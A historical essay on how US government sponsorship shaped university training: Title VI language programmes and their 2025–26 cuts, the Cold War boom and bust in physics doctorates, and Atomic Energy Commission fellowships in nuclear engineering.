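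The stronger complaint, which Kramer made in *Title VI ... Bring the Languages Back*, is that universities promoted the programme to Congress as language training and then spent much of the money on area studies. Congress originally called Title VI "Language Development", but by 1978 it had become "Foreign Studies and Language Development". Kramer quoted Lambert, who recalled that he and his colleagues always told Congress that without Title VI the country would run short of speakers of languages such as Cambodian. Lambert also said that area studies became dominant, perhaps because area specialists chaired most of the centres.

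Kramer also cited Kenneth Whitehead and John Lombardi. Whitehead, who ran Title VI in the 1980s, said that graduates in hard languages such as Arabic and Chinese were often not proficient enough for diplomacy or intelligence work. Lombardi, then chancellor of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote to the government in 2006 that universities were practised at taking narrowly focused federal programmes and "diffusing their intent". He advised that if the government wanted speakers of Arabic, it should pay only universities whose graduates passed a standard test.

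Lambert and colleagues, who were far more sympathetic to the centres, also found in 1984 that many specialists and trainees had low language proficiency, and that there was no objective way to measure it. In 2007 the committee still had little data on the fellows' language achievement, and the Department was relying on fellows to rate their own ability. Enrolment counts alone cannot show a sponsor whether it is still getting speakers of a language such as Arabic.

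It is less clear that Title VI caused the shift. Between 1997 and 2004, universities with Title VI centres produced 462 dissertations in Middle East area studies and 25 in Middle Eastern languages, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The ratio at other universities was about 10 to 1, which fits Kramer's complaint. But in Slavic studies it was about 7 to 1 at Title VI universities and 10 to 1 elsewhere, and both fields produced few language dissertations. The committee suggested a simpler explanation, that a language doctorate carries less prestige and leads to years of teaching beginners. Dissertation counts also do not measure language skill, since someone who writes about Egyptian politics may have learned excellent Arabic.

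Both sides could cite the same study. In a 2000 report quoted by Kramer, the National Foreign Language Center, a research institute, said that a broader mandate had replaced the original focus on language. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Language and International Studies*, the same report described Title VI as critical to the country's ability to teach uncommon languages. Universities with centres enrolled 59% of all graduate students of the less commonly taught languages and 81% of those studying the rarest. The Middle East Forum's *Education Dept. Should Have High-Ranking Official to Oversee Foreign-Language Study, Report Says* records that Kenneth Prewitt, a member of the 2007 committee, defended this breadth by arguing that nobody knows which language will be critical in 20 years, so "you need a reservoir".

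After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave Title VI a 26% increase, the largest in its history. For the next few years it told the Department which regions to favour, including Central and South Asia, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union. By 2005 it had dropped these instructions. The argument against such targeting, as the Congressional Research Service set it out, is that a new programme takes several years to plan and start, and the critical languages may have changed by then.

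### Critics of American foreign policy

Some of the people the government helped train came to oppose its policies. In 1968 young scholars of Asia, some of whom had held the language fellowships, founded the Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars to oppose the Vietnam War. The Cold War had given them a reason to study Asia and the money to do it, but it did not determine their conclusions. Whether this was a failure depends on what Congress intended to fund. A government that wants accurate knowledge of other countries may need experts who tell it when it is wrong, even if it is sometimes reluctant to fund them.

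The dispute peaked in 2003, when Stanley Kurtz, a conservative writer, told a House subcommittee that scholars hostile to American foreign policy dominated the Title VI centres and discouraged students from working for the government. His evidence was mostly examples of what particular scholars had written or taught, which could not show how common such views were or whether Title VI had influenced them. In October the House passed a bill to create a seven-member advisory board for Title VI, with some members from national security agencies. The bill barred the board from controlling what universities taught. Many academics still feared that the board would police their opinions, because universities would hesitate to annoy a body that advised on their funding. The Senate never passed the bill.

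In 2008 Congress chose a milder rule. Universities that apply for centres or fellowships must now describe how their activities will reflect diverse perspectives and a wide range of views, and how they will encourage government service and other work in areas of need. GAO found that the law sets no standard for judging these descriptions, and that the expert reviewers who score applications do not score them. In a sample of 27 successful universities, ten planned to favour fellowship applicants with suitable career goals or languages, and nine described initiatives to support federal careers or agencies. GAO did not check whether the universities carried out their plans.

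### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Presidents had tried to end Title VI before. The Nixon administration requested $1 million for 1973 and nothing for 1974, but Congress provided $12.5 million and $11.3 million for those years. Funding was about $71 million in 2022, when 98 centres won grants in a cycle due to run until 2025.

In 2025 the administration stopped the payments without waiting for Congress to agree. The U.S. Department of Education told universities that it would make no further awards to the centres or fellowships, citing a budget request that called the programmes "inconsistent with Administration priorities". It moved $85.7 million from these and a related study-abroad programme to other uses. According to a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives, this cancelled roughly 350 Title VI grants and more than 1,500 fellowships. Universities could ask the Department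 to reconsider, but *NewsNet March 2026*, the newsletter of ASEEES, an association of Slavic and Eurasian scholars, pointed out that the Department had already committed the money elsewhere.

Congress nevertheless provided money for 2026, and the administration tried to spend it on something closer to what Kramer had wanted. The Departments of Education and State replaced the usual Title VI competition with a $70 million programme called Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need. The new centres would teach languages important to national security and the economy, according to NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants*, a bulletin for private colleges.

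The White House then withdrew the money. On 28 September, two days before the financial year ended, Lieberman (2026) reported in *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* that it had announced an $810 million "pocket rescission". In a pocket rescission, a president asks Congress to cancel spending so late that the money expires before Congress can refuse. About $70 million of the total was for Title VI, according to *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million*, an appeal by the language advocacy group JNCL. The appeal warned that applicants might receive no awards at all and said that many members of Congress, and GAO, considered the move illegal.

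Universities may now find out how much of their language teaching depended on the federal 11%. Lambert and colleagues warned in 1984 that the least common languages were the most vulnerable, because every university faced the same pressure to drop small classes and all might do so at once.

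## American physics in the Cold War boom and bust

Scholars funded under Title VI still chose their own questions, though officials chose the languages. American physicists depended far more heavily on one kind of sponsor. After the Second World War, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, paid for nearly all basic physics research at universities, and the federal government wanted many more physicists. Historians have long debated whether this money changed physics. David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, argues that the large number of students changed it too.

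### The growth in doctorates

Between 1945 and 1951 American universities doubled their yearly output of physics doctorates every 1.7 years, whereas in the 1930s they had been on course to double it every 18 years. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, Kaiser (2012) took these rates from his earlier paper "Cold War Requisitions" and found that no other field grew as fast. Universities awarded about 24,000 physics doctorates between 1945 and 1975, and the number of universities awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970. Growth levelled off in the 1950s, resumed after Sputnik and ended in 1971.

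Population growth does not explain the rise in American physics doctorates, because the share of Americans aged 25 to 29, the usual age for doctoral study, fell during the same period. Britain and Canada are useful comparisons because they had worked with the United States on the atomic bomb and had similar doctoral degrees. Physics boomed there too just after the war. But in the decade after Sputnik, physics doctorates in Britain grew only as fast as British doctorates in general, and in Canada they grew almost 20% more slowly than other Canadian doctorates. Only the Soviet Union had a pattern like the American one. Physics was presumably just as interesting in Britain, so Cold War policy is the more likely cause of the second American surge.

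Women's share of American bachelor's degrees in physics fell as the field grew, from about a sixth in the 1930s to about 4% soon after World War II (Kaiser, 2020, MIT lecture).

### The argument for more physicists

Officials and leading physicists described scientists as a strategic material. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called scientific manpower a "tool of war" that the country should stockpile and ration. In December 1950, twelve days after the president declared a national emergency over Korea, Smyth told a scientific meeting that the United States had to plan for the next two decades.

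Some people doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead. The National Manpower Council, a research group at Columbia University, warned that scientists "cannot be stockpiled like commodities", according to Physics Today's *Scientific manpower*. In *Places of birth and training of physicists*, which came out of a Navy-sponsored study, Murdoch and White (1950) acknowledged that there was no obvious formula for predicting how many scientists the country would need, but they still predicted that the number would keep growing.

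Between 1955 and 1961, two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, published three long studies of Soviet training. The CIA secretly funded their research centres. The most influential number was a ratio from DeWitt's tables, which seemed to show that the Soviet Union produced two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States. Both men warned against such comparisons because a large share of Soviet students took correspondence courses, often while working full time, and Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side. Newspapers, the CIA and the Defense Department repeated the ratio without the warnings.

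The ratio was also wrong. Kaiser found in DeWitt's tables that it covered engineering, agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics. When he dropped agriculture and health and added science and mathematics, the Soviet lead shrank by a factor of ten. In physics, the United States was producing twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union.

The books were on public sale, so anyone could have done this check at the time, but the people best placed to do it had little reason to. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate who knew President Eisenhower, urged him to use Sputnik as a pretext to expand scientific training. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, repeated the ratio on the radio, although his pencilled notes on the script show that he did not know where it came from. Kaiser does not accuse them of misconduct, since lobbying for physics was part of their job. He compares the episode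 to a speculative bubble, in which hype attracts attention and then money, which seems to confirm the hype.

He probably overstates part of the effect. He treats the 1958 Act's graduate fellowships as a 70% increase in the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences, but the fellowships were open to every field.

### The job market collapses

Inflation-adjusted federal spending on research and development fell for a decade after 1966 and did not regain its peak until 1983, according to *Santa Barbara, physics, and the long 1970s* (Mody, 2013). The aerospace industry cut jobs at the same time. Pentagon auditors concluded in 1969 that funding open-ended university physics had been a poor investment, while students protested the military's presence on campus. The government also stopped exempting graduate students from the draft.

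The American Institute of Physics ran a placement service that matched young physicists with employers. Into the mid-1960s it had more employers than applicants. In 1968 nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 jobs, and in 1971 there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs in universities, industry and government laboratories combined. The service didn't list every job, because professors placed many students through private recommendations. That was also true during the earlier shortage of applicants, so the swing to about 20 applicants per job still indicates a collapse.

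Physics soon attracted fewer students. The number of physics doctorates fell 47% between its peak and 1980, compared with 8% for all fields together. Doctorates fell 42% in mathematics, 31% in chemistry and 30% in engineering.

### Quantum mechanics in large classes

Kaiser's evidence that student numbers changed the content of physics comes mostly from the teaching of quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. The theory gives only the probability of each possible result of a measurement, and physicists have disagreed since the 1920s about what that implies, including whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. In the 1930s, J. Robert Oppenheimer devoted nearly 20% of his Berkeley lecture notes to such questions.

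In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) compared lecture notes from 1950s courses for first-year graduate students. Where he had no enrolment records, he estimated class size from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later, and the estimates matched the records in the cases he could check. When classes were three times as large, the share of time spent on interpretation was about a fifth as large. At Duke University in 1950, Lothar Nordheim taught a dozen students and spent two lectures on one experiment that shows particles behaving like waves. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many students at Cornell, told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it contained "too much philosophy".

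Kaiser's best evidence is his comparison of courses at large and small departments, because the courses were taught in the same postwar decade. But his endnotes list fewer than a dozen sets of lecture notes, and the departments differed in ways other than size, such as how much nuclear research their staff did.

Examinations also shifted from physical interpretation toward calculation. From 1929 to 1969, doctoral students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) kept shared notebooks of the questions their examiners asked. In the 1930s examiners often asked what the theory's equations meant physically. In 1953 a student complained that studying "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless, because the examiners had asked only for standard calculations.

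Stanford's physics department admitted 10 to 12 graduate students a year in the early 1950s and 37 in 1969. As numbers rose, its examiners replaced essays with calculations and considered true-or-false questions to save marking time. In 1972, when the intake fell to 16, 40% of the problems in a revised examination required short answers or essays, nearly double the share of the previous decade.

Kaiser and his assistants also sorted all 6,261 homework problems in 33 American textbooks published between 1949 and 1979 by whether students had to calculate or explain something in words. Only about 10% required an explanation in words, but the share rose to almost half in books published soon after enrolments collapsed.

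Teachers had been able to choose between two earlier quantum mechanics textbooks, by Leonard Schiff and David Bohm, who had both worked with Oppenheimer at Berkeley. Schiff's 1949 book introduced the Schrödinger equation on page 21. Bohm's, published in 1951, reached it on page 191, after chapters on interpretation. Reviewers admired both, but Schiff's became the standard text and went through three editions. This is weaker evidence of what teachers preferred than it seems, because Princeton forced Bohm out after he refused to name names to a congressional committee, and he left the country within months of his book's publication.

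Students became much better at calculating and spent less time on what the calculations meant. They did not necessarily learn less. Kaiser points out that some problems in later editions of Schiff's textbook would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier.

### From teaching to research

Changes in teaching affect a field's direction mainly if they reach research, and Kaiser found one clear case in which they did. In the early 1950s Berkeley's physics department, which had more than 200 graduate students, let a young theorist go after a year and a half. The department head said that the theorist's research and teaching were satisfactory and that his subject, an abstract part of quantum theory, might turn out to be important. But the subject did not produce topics that students could finish as doctoral theses, and the department needed someone "more useful". The department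 had recently sped up another young physicist's promotion largely because he was good at devising thesis problems.

This is a single dismissal, but the pressure behind it would apply wherever professors supervise many students. These professors need a steady supply of problems that a beginner can solve in a few years, so they have reason to avoid very hard subjects or ones that might lead nowhere.

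Physicists also specialised more narrowly. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, grew from under 5,000 pages in 1951 to over 30,000 in 1974. Its editor blamed the large number of new graduates, whose theses had to be published. Leaders of the American Physical Society resisted splitting the journal because they feared that physicists would lose touch with one another's work. In 1965 the society let members subscribe to half of the journal, and only 45% kept both halves. The journal split into four in 1970. Research money grew along with student numbers, though, and would have produced more papers even with fewer students.

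### Other explanations for the change in teaching

Physicists stopped discussing how to interpret quantum mechanics without having settled the question. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported on a *Nature* survey in which researchers still disagreed widely.

The war is a more plausible cause. The historian Peter Galison argues in *Physics between War and Peace* that it affected every part of postwar physics. Physicists who had spent years producing numbers for bombs and radar under extreme time pressure may have brought the habit back to their classrooms. Kaiser responds that several veterans of the wartime projects went on teaching interpretation, including Nordheim, who had run the physics division at Oak Ridge, where the government separated uranium for the atomic bomb. Kaiser also tested whether industry's demand for practical physicists was responsible,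 since in 1953, for the first time, more new PhDs went into industry than into universities. He found no link between the kind of quantum mechanics course students had taken and the jobs they took.

He also found that in Britain and the Soviet Union, where physics enrolments had also surged, textbooks contained few discussion problems until enrolments fell. Authors in France, West Germany and Austria, which had no such surge, kept writing long chapters on interpretation. This fits his argument, but it fits the wartime explanation just as well, because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were also the countries that had built atomic bombs by the early 1950s.

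The quick reversal of the early 1970s supports Kaiser's explanation, since wartime habits seem unlikely to have disappeared within two years of a fall in enrolments. But military funding was shrinking at the same time, and young people had turned against the physics of the Cold War. In *One Person's Golden Age Is Another Person's Catastrophic Crash*, the physicist Chad Orzel doubted that researchers returned to foundational questions because particle theory had stalled and jobs were scarce, since few of those who made the important advances seemed to be frustrated particle theorists.

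### Forman and Kevles on military money

The historian of physics Paul Forman made the strongest case that money redirected physics. In a 1987 article he calculated that funding for basic physics research at American universities grew 25-fold in about 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, provided 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. In a passage Kaiser quotes, Forman argued that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". In his view, they thought they were pursuing their own questions but had become instruments of their military sponsors.

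Physicists at the time acknowledged their field's connection to national security. Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a large part of American physics had related to it in one way or another for fifteen years.

In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles agreed with Forman that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he argued that there was no undistorted physics to compare defence-funded physics with, because physicists have always had patrons, and a different patron would have produced a different physics but not a purer one.

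In the early 1960s Nicolaas Bloembergen, Charles Townes and other physicists advised the government on whether lasers could destroy incoming missiles. AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018) reports that their work on very intense light launched a new field, nonlinear optics, and later earned Bloembergen a Nobel Prize. Forman could argue that the physicists studied this subject because the military wanted a weapon, while Kevles could argue that it was fundamental physics by any standard.

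Kevles is right that historians have no neutral physics to use as a baseline, which makes it hard to say that military money made the subject worse. But the question of whether the money changed physicists' choice of problems needs only a comparison group with a different sponsor. The United States offers few candidates, because in 1954 only about 2% of the money came from elsewhere. Three kinds of evidence would help:

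- Thesis topics in the United States and in countries where the military paid for less of university physics, year by year from before the war.
- The later work of physicists whose support moved from a military to a civilian agency.
- Proposals that military agencies turned down, and whether the applicants found other money for the same idea or changed the subject.

Forman's case that sponsors steered research would be well supported if most of the rejected applicants changed topics, and much weaker if most kept working on the same problems. The withdrawal of military money around 1970 can't easily separate his explanation from Kaiser's, because student numbers fell at the same time.

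Kaiser thinks Forman's account leaves out how universities used the money. They spent much of it on training students, who needed courses, examinations and thesis topics. If Kaiser is right, a sponsor could change a field without favouring any topic, by paying for more students than professors could teach in the old way.

### The next boom

American physics went through this cycle again. In 1986 the director of the National Science Foundation began warning of a coming shortage of scientists and engineers. The foundation projected a shortfall of 675,000 by 2010, but its projections accounted for supply and not demand. Defence spending under President Reagan and fear of Japanese competition also drew students in, and the yearly number of physics doctorates climbed almost to its earlier peak. The Cold War then ended, and by 2002 the number had fallen 26% from its 1990s high, compared with 6%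 for all fields. Unemployment among scientists and mathematicians with PhDs reached double digits. Congress held hearings, and the foundation closed the division that had made the forecast.

In *Falling Behind?*, the demographer Michael Teitelbaum describes a repeating cycle of alarm, boom and bust in American scientific training. The length of training is part of the problem. Someone who began a physics doctorate in 1965 saw employers competing for physicists. If the degree took six years, that student finished in 1971, when 20 applicants were competing for each job on the placement register. Economists have tried to model these swings since the 1950s, but a National Research Council panel concluded in 2000 that nobody had yet produced accurate forecasts.

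The people who raise the alarm usually lose little when it proves false. In both booms, professors gained research assistants, while students gave up years of earnings and then found few jobs in their field.

Some physics students moved to other work, and so did some of their teachers. Mody describes how physicists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, responded to falling grants and enrolments by starting a master's degree in building scientific instruments. Students in the program built a digital heart-rate monitor and a sound mixer that a blind undergraduate could read by touch. One of the program's founders, Virgil Elings, gave up high-energy physics for medical instruments and in 1987 co-founded a company that became a leading maker of microscopes.

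## Atomic Energy Commission fellowships and nuclear engineering

The Atomic Energy Commission was one of the main sponsors of American university physics after World War II, and it also paid students directly. Between 1948 and 1952 it awarded general fellowships in almost any science. From 1957 it paid for graduate training in nuclear engineering, a subject that universities had hardly taught before, and it set much of what the fellows studied in their first year.

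### General fellowships in the sciences

The Commission contracted with the National Research Council to choose its first fellows. Its research director, Fisk, had rejected any suggestion that he run a federal programme of university research before a national science foundation existed, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. Physics Today's *Fellowships* (1948) reported that the first 44 fellows received from $1,600 for doctoral study to $3,000 for postdoctoral work.

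Most fellows had no access to secret information, and they owed the Commission no work afterwards. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the Commission's main scientific advisory committee, defended this policy to Congress in *A Letter to Senator McMahon* (1949). He argued that basic research outside any one agency's control was a major source of discoveries, so the country gained even if the fellows never worked on atomic energy. He cited an estimate that, even in the most relevant fields, no more than 15% of American scientists would join atomic energy programmes.

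The table shows the new awards for each academic year and is drawn from Pollard, Andrews and colleagues (1980), in *ORAU*. William Pollard directed the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, a group of southern universities that later ran the fellowships. The physical sciences here include chemistry, geology, mathematics and engineering.

| Academic year | Applicants | New awards | Doctoral, physical sciences | Doctoral, biological sciences | Postdoctoral |
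|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | 1,181 | 250 | 154 | 57 | 39 |
| 1949–50 | 702 | 255 | 118 | 65 | 72 |
| 1950–51 | 436 | 149 | 121 | 27 | 1 |
| 1951–52 | 660 | 266 | 159 | 64 | 43 |
| Total | 2,979 | 920 | 552 | 213 | 155 |

In 1951–52, 343 people held AEC fellowships, including renewals. Of the 300 doctoral students among them, 87 were in physics, according to Physics Today's *AEC Fellows for 1951–52* (1952).

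In 1953 the Oak Ridge institute traced what 863 former fellows had done when their fellowships ended. Of the 557 whose employers it knew, 298 had gone to universities and colleges, 147 to industry, 84 to the Commission and 28 to other government agencies. Another 200 were still studying. The Commission had hired 15% of those with known employers, the same as the ceiling Oppenheimer had quoted, although some of the fellows in industry may have worked for Commission contractors. The fellowships were a poor way to staff the Commission but a reasonable way to support American science, which is how Oppenheimer had justified the money.

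### The loyalty dispute of 1949

On 12 May 1949 Representative W. Sterling Cole charged that Hans Freistadt, a graduate student in physics at the University of North Carolina, was a Communist. The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position* reports that Freistadt held a $1,600 fellowship and admitted the charge. Four days after Cole made it, the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission opened hearings. When a congressman asked David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, whether he would keep a Communist in school at the government's expense, Lilienthal answered "I would," according to Time.

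Freistadt did no secret work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949) reported that a few other fellows had once shown some interest in the Communist Party but that none was still a member or sympathiser. Lilienthal nevertheless gave way and agreed that all fellows, whether or not their work was secret, would have to swear loyalty and sign an affidavit that they were not Communists. Freistadt lost both his fellowship and his part-time teaching job.

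Several leading scientists accepted the affidavit in the hope of avoiding something worse. The physicist Leo Szilard attacked them in the issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that printed Oppenheimer's letter. He argued that if it was reasonable to demand an affidavit, it was also reasonable to disbelieve it and investigate everyone who signed. Within three months, Congress required a loyalty investigation of every fellow, through a rider it added in August to the spending bill that included the Commission's money.

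Senator O'Mahoney proposed the rider, and the Federation of American Scientists canvassed his colleagues about it. Some senators wrongly believed that fellows outside secret work could learn atomic secrets. The largest group thought the government should never educate anyone of doubtful loyalty, though many of its members privately disliked the measure and supported it because they felt the public wanted something done.

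The National Academy of Sciences, the Council's parent body, then recommended that the Council stop running the fellowships. *Institute Doings*, a 1950 news column in Physics Today, reports that the Council agreed to renew existing doctoral fellowships but award no new ones, and to give postdoctoral fellowships only to people whose work required secret information. New postdoctoral awards fell from 72 to one.

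The Commission found four regional groups of universities and laboratories to choose new doctoral fellows, and it required the fellows' research to be sufficiently related to atomic energy. Under the Council, students had been free to choose subjects far from that field. New awards in biology fell from 65 to 27 in 1950–51, while those in the physical sciences hardly changed.

The new condition is a plausible cause, since many biologists would have struggled to meet it. The loyalty investigation may also have deterred applicants, or the four separate boards may have confused them. Pollard and colleagues noted that applications fell in the year the boards took over. In 1951–52 the Oak Ridge institute ran a single national competition, and biology recovered to 64 awards even though the loyalty rule still applied, so that rule alone cannot explain the earlier fall. Congress's desire to control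 what fellows believed had led the Commission to restrict what they could study.

### From general to special fellowships

Szilard had also predicted that loyalty investigations would spread to the National Science Foundation, which Congress was then debating. The House voted in March 1950 to require them. But by Pollard's account, the Foundation's fellowships required no loyalty investigation when it opened. They covered the same sciences as the Commission's fellowships. The Commission decided that the two programmes were identical and ended its own. It took no new applications after March 1951, and the scheme ended in September 1953, according to the title of its final report, *Atomic Energy Commission predoctoral and postdoctoral fellowships*.

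After that the Commission paid only for training in what it called special fields, including radiation protection, industrial medicine and industrial hygiene (protecting workers from hazards such as toxic dust). It expected reactors to use unusual metals such as beryllium and wanted specialists who could control the risks of handling them. It planned for about eight fellows in industrial hygiene a year and sometimes could not find that many qualified applicants. Meanwhile, the Public Health Service created far more training places in the same schools, and the Commission closed its scheme in 1963 after 80 fellows. A small fellowship scheme can make little difference when another agency is spending heavily on the same departments.

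### Building a new discipline

A nuclear reactor controls a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Older branches of engineering could deal with the pumps, pressure vessels and turbines, but they offered little on how the neutrons behaved or on metals that became brittle or radioactive inside the reactor. During the Second World War, the people who understood these problems worked in secret government laboratories, and universities had neither the knowledge nor the permission to teach the subject.

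Training therefore began in the laboratories. *Implanting a Discipline* (Johnston, 2009) traces it to a 1946 school at the Oak Ridge laboratory, whose roughly 50 participants included Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who later championed nuclear submarines. In 1950 the Commission opened the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology, which admitted only American citizens and taught classified material. Its first class had 46 students from the Commission and military contractors, and in 1951 most students came from companies working on naval reactors. The first influential textbook on reactor theory was a 71-page summary of the school's lectures. According to its foreword, most of the work was still secret.

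President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 and a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 opened nuclear engineering to universities and private companies. Power companies in the South wanted government help training the engineers they would need, and cited forecasts that the country would need about 2,000 scientists and engineers a year.

Universities weren't ready to teach nuclear engineering. In 1955, Andrew Longacre of the University of Illinois warned that government laboratories and their contractors had already hired nearly everyone with suitable training, and that there was no agreement on what a nuclear engineer should learn. In 1959, the University of Cincinnati advertised for a physicist or an engineer of almost any kind to teach the subject, with reactor operating experience "desirable, but not necessary".

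The Commission tried to solve all of these problems at once. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) told Congress that it had begun giving universities money for laboratory equipment. It was also lending them uranium for assemblies too small to sustain a chain reaction, so students could experiment without the dangers of a working reactor. Three universities had received loans and another 12 had been approved for them. One of the Commission's laboratories had designed a small reactor, the Argonaut, mainly for teaching. In the summer of 1956, 90 college teachers took two-month courses in reactor technology, and the Commission planned for about 200 the following summer.

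The Atomic Energy Commission also offered up to 150 fellowships in nuclear energy technology for 1957–58. By then its officials thought the National Science Foundation's fellowships were not producing enough nuclear scientists and engineers. They also told Congress they hoped the awards would encourage universities to start or expand graduate courses in the subject.

The scheme, soon renamed the Special Fellowships in Nuclear Science and Engineering, gave the Commission much more control than its general fellowships had. The Oak Ridge institute and a board of engineers and scientists, working with the Commission, specified the first-year graduate courses, including reactor physics, reactor chemistry and reactor technology. Universities that wanted fellows sent in proposals, and the Commission accepted those that agreed to teach these courses. A faculty adviser at each university had to certify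 that the fellows were taking the courses and that their thesis work was in the proper area.

The government chose both the students, as it would for a fellowship, and their subject, as it would for a training grant. The National Defense Fellowships left both choices largely to universities.

Forty-three universities took part in the fellowship programme at various times. By the time it ended in 1973, the Commission had supported 1,380 fellows for about $13 million, or a little over $5,000 for each year of study. The fellowships were only part of the Commission's spending on education. Poor (1963) reports in *The Atomic Energy Commission and Nuclear Education* that this spending rose from about $1.5 million a year, for the original general fellowships, to about $8.2 million in 1963. Poor, who ran the Commission's education division, guessed that its programmes had helped at least 25,000 people,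 but acknowledged that nobody could count them with certainty.

Commission funding drew universities into nuclear engineering before they knew what to teach. A professor at Wayne State University wrote in 1959 that he felt obliged to offer the subject because the Commission was spending so much to promote it. He also complained that scientists rather than teachers had written most of the textbooks, and that the books contained too few problems for students to solve. Notre Dame's department stressed basic physics, while others stressed engineering design.

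To settle the matter the Commission turned to the American Society for Engineering Education, which in 1960 worked with the new American Nuclear Society on a definition. Their committee described nuclear engineering as a branch of engineering concerned with the release, control and use of energy from nuclear sources. It listed what graduates should know:

- reactor analysis and design
- the effects of radiation, and shielding against it
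- uses for radiation
- the processing and control of radioactive materials
- the design of nuclear energy systems

By the mid-1960s American universities taught a fairly uniform curriculum, and in 1965 the Commission closed the Oak Ridge reactor school.

### Why Britain did not create nuclear engineers

Johnston compares the United States with Britain, which had taken part in the wartime project and also kept its reactor work under government control. The British authority ran a reactor school at Harwell from 1955, with a 12-week course much like the one at Oak Ridge. But Britain did not make nuclear engineering a separate profession or, for the most part, a separate university subject.

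Johnston attributes much of the difference to Christopher Hinton, who ran the industrial side of the British programme. Hinton had been an engineer at the chemical company ICI and saw nuclear power as an extension of existing technologies. He believed students should first become mechanical, chemical or electrical engineers and learn about reactors afterwards, and he lobbied Manchester and Cambridge for courses on that model. When Queen Mary College in London asked him to recommend a professor of nuclear engineering, he suggested appointing a conventional engineer and sending him to Harwell for six months. In 1957 John Kay, who had worked under Hinton, proposed a postgraduate course at Imperial College for people who already had an engineering degree.

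Some people inside the British authority disagreed. J. V. Dunworth, who headed its reactor division, said reactors were orders of magnitude more complex than ordinary power stations and needed their own kind of engineer. He had little effect. The civil service had grades for chemical, civil, electrical and mechanical engineers and saw no reason to add another. The established engineering institutions, which had members to protect, also opposed a separate Institution of Nuclear Engineers when its founders proposed one in 1958.

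Johnston calls the result in both countries a "State-managed discipline", and the comparison supports him. The technology was the same, but university courses differed because officials had different ideas about the subject, so physics alone did not require a separate department of nuclear engineering.

He may give government slightly too much credit in the American case. The Commission paid for the new departments, but two professional societies wrote the definition of nuclear engineering, and their members had an interest in finding that it was a separate discipline. His evidence on American universities also relies heavily on the archives of the Midwestern group that worked with Argonne, one of the Commission's laboratories. Departments elsewhere may have felt less pressure from the government or more from local industry.

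American graduates knew more about reactors than British mechanical engineers who had taken a reactor course, but the American degree was tied to one industry. The British engineers could build something else if reactor orders stopped.

### What the training favoured and what it left thin

The required courses centred on the design and operation of reactors but did not clearly favour one type. In the late 1950s the American Commission was building or studying many designs, while Canada's programme concentrated on one. The strongest pull towards one kind of reactor probably came from employers, especially the Navy's contractors, who filled the Oak Ridge school in 1951.

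Neither the fellowships' named first-year courses nor the 1960 list includes radioactive waste disposal or accident analysis, two subjects that later troubled the industry. Universities may still have taught them, since a course on processing radioactive materials could have covered waste, and fellows could also take electives.

The Commission itself was working on both waste and reactor safety. Its January 1957 report to Congress has a chapter on wastes, including plans for future research, and a section on reactor safety experiments. The Commission's laboratories were studying how radioactive material escapes from damaged fuel and how to contain it. But the Commission did much less to turn this knowledge into university courses than it did for reactor design.

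According to Poor, the Oak Ridge school was still teaching reactor hazard evaluation in 1963. Poor also said that the Commission kept reviewing its own courses to make sure that universities did not already offer them. If officials followed that policy, universities were still not teaching hazard evaluation adequately six years after the fellowships began.

The Commission also trained radiation protection specialists under a separate fellowship. This may have been the best way to produce experts, but it made safety a different career from reactor design.

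A better test of the fellowships' influence on research would compare fellows' theses with those of other nuclear engineers in the same departments, counting how many in each group dealt with fuel, neutrons, accidents or waste. Advisers had to send the Oak Ridge institute an abstract of every thesis a fellow completed, so the fellows' topics could be counted from those abstracts. The comparison would miss the Commission's effect on the departments themselves, because fellows and other students took many of the same courses.

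### Who stayed in nuclear work

The Oak Ridge institute surveyed its former nuclear science and engineering fellows several times. In 1971 it wrote to 1,330 of them, and 1,272 replied, a far higher response rate than most such surveys get.

| Main activity in 1971 | Former fellows | Share in the nuclear field |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 385 | 79% |
| Government, including the Commission | 276 | 89% |
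| University teaching | 170 | 85% |
| Military | 114 | 66% |
| Other work | 38 | 42% |
| Further study | 289 | 92% |
| All | 1,272 | 83% |

Leaving out those who were still studying lowers the overall rate to 80%. That is still high, especially for 1971, when the job market for physicists had collapsed. The fellows had trained for an industry that was still growing.

The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many fellows would have become nuclear engineers without the money. They had chosen a specialised programme, and many would probably have found jobs in a growing industry anyway. The Commission's stronger claim is that it created the departments where they studied, and a survey of fellows cannot test that.

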